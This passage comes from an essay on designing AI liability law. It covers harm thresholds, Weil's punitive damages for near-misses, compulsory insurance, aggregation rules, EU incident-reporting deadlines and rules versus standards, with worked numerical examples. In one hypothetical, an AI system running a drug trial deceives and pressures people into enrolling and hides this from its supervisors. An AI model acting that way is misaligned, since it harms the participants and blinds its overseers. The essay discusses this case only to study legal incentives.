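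The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability laws, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Legal experts told Eastland that those laws may be too weak. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If he is right, the 30% chance of winning in the model is too high for some incidents, and a threshold that leaves smaller harms to existing law would leave many victims without compensation.

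### Punitive damages for near-misses

None of these proposals solves the problem of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Weil's own proposal would charge developers for that risk when something smaller goes wrong. Courts would add punitive damages (payments beyond the victims' actual losses) whenever an incident suggested that the developer had risked a much larger catastrophe.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough participants honestly, it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each. Suppose a jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average damage of $1 trillion. The expected damage is $2 billion,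 so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

The ARCH Act would not apply to that trial if nobody died, because $10 million of losses and 100 injuries are both far below its thresholds. Weil's proposal could therefore impose its largest penalties on incidents that fall below a catastrophe threshold. Its punitive damages would also make up the shortfall in the model, where an average of $16 million per incident would raise a $20 billion developer's expected payment under strict liability from $86 million to the full $102 million. If only one incident in ten revealed a risk of catastrophe, the punitive damages would have to be about $161 million for each of those incidents.

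The proposal also has a cutoff, since someone must decide which losses count as uninsurable. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. He would start with a low cutoff and let a developer raise it by showing that it could insure more. This cutoff doesn't create a notch like the ARCH Act's, because the developer is supposed to pay for the risk either way. Raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion moves some of that risk from punitive damages to ordinary compensation.

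The law would need to change first. Courts currently require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the actual loss. In the clinical trial, the multiple would be 200. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could change the malice or recklessness requirement, though constitutional limits on large awards might be harder to overcome.

The size of the unrealized risk would be extremely hard to estimate. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, punitive damages would be $2 billion under the first estimate and $20 million under the second. Weil replies that juries don't need to be accurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. He also points out that regulators have to make similar estimates, usually before they have seen how a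 system fails. Both points are reasonable, but an award 100 times too large could still bankrupt an individual developer over a $10 million incident.

Large penalties for near-misses could also lead developers to hide these warnings. In the clinical trial, the developer could avoid a $2 billion penalty by concealing that its system had deceived people. It might offer each participant $1 million to settle before their lawyers obtained the logs, which would cost only $100 million in total.

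A developer could also suppress warnings without hiding anything, by fixing only the failures that lead to lawsuits. For example, it might stop its models from running clinical trials but leave their tendency to deceive people unchanged. Weil accepts that the cheapest way to prevent smaller harms might do little about uninsurable ones, but sees no strong reason to think this is likely. He told Filan that punitive damages should be higher for incidents where preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk, so that a developer would gain the most from fixing the underlying fault.

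This proposal deals well with superficial fixes, provided courts can identify the underlying fault. It doesn't prevent concealment, and may encourage it by attaching the largest awards to the most informative incidents. Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from investigating risks therefore applies strongly here. A duty to report near-misses would help, particularly if it had no minimum damage threshold.

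Weil also acknowledges that the approach fails if developers can be confident that small warning incidents won't occur before a catastrophe. Courts would then have no smaller incident for which to award punitive damages, and developers would take too much risk.

### Insurance requirements

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the required coverage increasing with their models' dangerous capabilities. Insurers would charge for the risk before any harm occurred, and a developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough money to cover itself couldn't release the model. Premiums can rise gradually with the risk, so they need not jump at a threshold.

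Insurance has to be compulsory because a developer has little reason to buy enough of it voluntarily. Shavell explains that someone with $30,000 who insures against $100,000 of liability spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have paid. In the model, a developer with $20 billion would have to pay about $16 million per expected incident to insure the damage beyond its assets, and that money would protect only victims.

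If insurance paid the first $10 billion and the developer paid the next $20 billion, the unpaid damage per incident would fall from $16 million to $12 million. Even the largest policy the market normally sells would leave most of the gap. A shared industry fund, like the second layer of nuclear insurance, could cover more. But Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model because it caps what the industry owes. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe but nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

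Insurance can also weaken the incentive to take care. According to Shavell, it works well when insurers can observe precautions and adjust the premium, but not when precautions are hard to observe. An insurer can check whether a developer has encrypted its model weights, but will find it much harder to judge whether a safety team properly investigated a strange test result. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that compulsory insurance can keep people with few assets out of an activity they should be allowed to take part in.

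### Adding incidents together

An aggregation rule stops a developer from escaping a threshold by splitting harm. But it can also bring back the notch that uncertainty about the size of each incident had mostly smoothed out, because the developer knows how much damage has already counted toward the total.

Suppose the law adds up damage over a twelve-month period and applies strict liability to all of it once the total passes $1 billion. The table compares how much the next incident adds to expected liability under this rule and under one that applies strict liability only to damage beyond the first $1 billion. Both calculations ignore any later incidents.

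| Damage already counted | Strict liability for the whole total | Strict liability only above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $70 million | $63 million |
| $950 million | $224 million | $84 million |
| More than $1 billion | $102 million | $102 million |

When total damage stands at $950 million, the next incident has a 20% chance of taking it over the line. Crossing it would add $665 million of expected liability for the earlier damage alone. The developer would therefore act as if the average incident did more than twice its actual damage. It might withdraw a risky product, and it would have a strong reason to challenge the damage figures for earlier incidents. If strict liability applied only to damage above $1 billion, the expected cost would rise steadily, and the aggregation rule would still catch harm-splitting.

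### European reporting deadlines

Reporting rules can also be graduated by varying the deadline with the type of harm. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to send a first report within a fixed number of days of learning that their model was involved in the harm, and that number depends on the type of harm.

| Type of serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
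|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report can therefore be brief and leave open how much harm occurred.

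When a single death triggers the duty to report, developers gain nothing by keeping the count at 50. A company could still get ten more days to report by describing a cybersecurity breach as damage to property. But under SB 53, leaving a few injuries out of the count can remove the duty to report altogether, which is a much larger advantage than ten extra days.

Words such as "serious" still leave room for argument, and the authorities will probably receive more reports of minor incidents, but that burden seems manageable. In the model, a $1 billion reporting threshold would capture 10 of every 1,000 incidents, and a $100 million threshold would capture 100. A regulator that received only 10 would learn very little about the smaller failures that often come before large ones.

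### The case for a bright line

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow set out the main economic argument for fixed lines in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). With a rule, such as a speed limit, lawmakers decide what the law requires before people act. With a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, a court decides much of this afterward. A rule takes more effort to write because lawmakers must work out the details, but less effort to apply.

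Suppose a rule costs $2 million to write and $50,000 per case to apply, while a standard costs $200,000 to write and $500,000 per case to apply. The rule is cheaper once there are more than four cases. This is why, in Kaplow's argument, rules suit common situations and standards suit rare, varied ones. AI catastrophes are rare, which counts against fixing the details in advance. But developers have to decide what belongs in their safety plans every time they release a model, and a fixed definition can save them a lot of legal advice.

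A bright line is also easy to apply to most incidents. In the model, fewer than one in 200 incidents causes between $800 million and $1.25 billion of damage. A court could place nearly all the others on the correct side of the line without an exact estimate, so most of the expensive disputes would concern a few cases.

Small developers and their customers benefit if a demanding law doesn't apply to every minor failure. A fixed figure also limits what officials can do, which was part of the case for the threshold in Anthropic's draft federal bill. Critics objected that the draft let technology companies set acceptable body counts, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The effect of a high figure depends on what crossing it triggers. It protects developers from arbitrary decisions if crossing it lets the government block a product, but it mostly protects them from victims'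 claims if crossing it gives victims a right to compensation.

The alternative to a fixed line can be vague. In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". According to Eastland, the warning didn't specify the consequences for companies that don't. It contains no number to manipulate, but a developer can't tell whether it covers every failed test.

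Fixed lines give people notice, but that notice is most useful when people can control the quantity being measured. A company can control the size of a training run but not the damage from an accident.

### Smooth and bumpy laws

The law professor Adam Kolber challenges sharp lines more generally in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). He calls a law smooth if a gradual change in the facts produces a gradual change in the result. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), he compares a smooth law to a dimmer switch, which brightens a room slightly with each small turn. His example of a bumpy law is a longer sentence for selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. Someone who sells at 999 feet gets the full increase and someone who sells at 1,001 feet gets none, although the two sales are almost equally harmful.

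Kolber (2020) argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that smoothing the law makes it less vulnerable to mistakes about where a line belongs. Nobody has a convincing reason for setting catastrophic harm at $1 billion instead of $800 million. Under the ARCH Act, that choice would determine whether the victims of a $900 million attack could expect to recover $270 million or the full $900 million.

Kolber's argument is weaker against some notches than others. Negligence has a sharp notch, because a developer that takes just enough care owes nothing, while one that takes slightly less may owe for all the harm. But the developer controls how much care it takes, and taking enough to avoid liability makes the public safer. This notch is also why Shavell found that negligence could persuade a developer with limited assets to take proper care. A notch based on recorded harm mostly rewards the developer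 for lowering the recorded figure.

Replacing a clear line with a vague one can also lead developers to take the wrong amount of care, as Craswell and Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Suppose a developer can spend $40, $50, $60 or $70 million a year on safety, and $50 million would serve the public best. The developer's total cost is its safety spending plus its expected liability.

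| Safety spending | Expected harm | Cost under a clear standard | Cost under a slightly vague standard | Cost under a very vague standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $80 million | $120 million | $112 million | $64 million |
| $50 million | $60 million | $50 million | $80 million | $66 million |
| $60 million | $52 million | $60 million | $65 million | $73 million |
| $70 million | $47 million | $70 million | $70 million | $80 million |

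With a clear standard of $50 million, the developer spends exactly that. Under the slightly vague standard, the chance that a court would find it negligent after an accident is 90% if it spends $40 million, 50% at $50 million, 10% at $60 million and zero at $70 million. The developer spends $60 million, since the extra $10 million greatly reduces that risk. Under the very vague standard, the chances at the same spending levels are 30%, 27%, 25% and 22%. The developer spends only $40 million because more care makes little difference to the outcome.

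Lawmakers can make a rule smoother without making it vague. For example, they could let victims recover a share of their losses without proving fault, rising evenly from 0% at $500 million of total damage to 100% at $1.5 billion. If victims kept a 30% chance of recovering the rest, lowering a recorded loss from $1,010 million to $990 million would save the developer about $27 million, compared with $713 million under the ARCH Act. But the exact damage figure would matter over a much wider range. Near $1.5 billion, each extra dollar of recorded damage would cost the developer about $2.

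Applying strict liability only to damage above $1 billion is simpler and never charges the developer more than a dollar for each dollar of harm. But the first $1 billion stays under negligence, so the victims of a $5 billion disaster would expect to recover $4.3 billion instead of the full amount.
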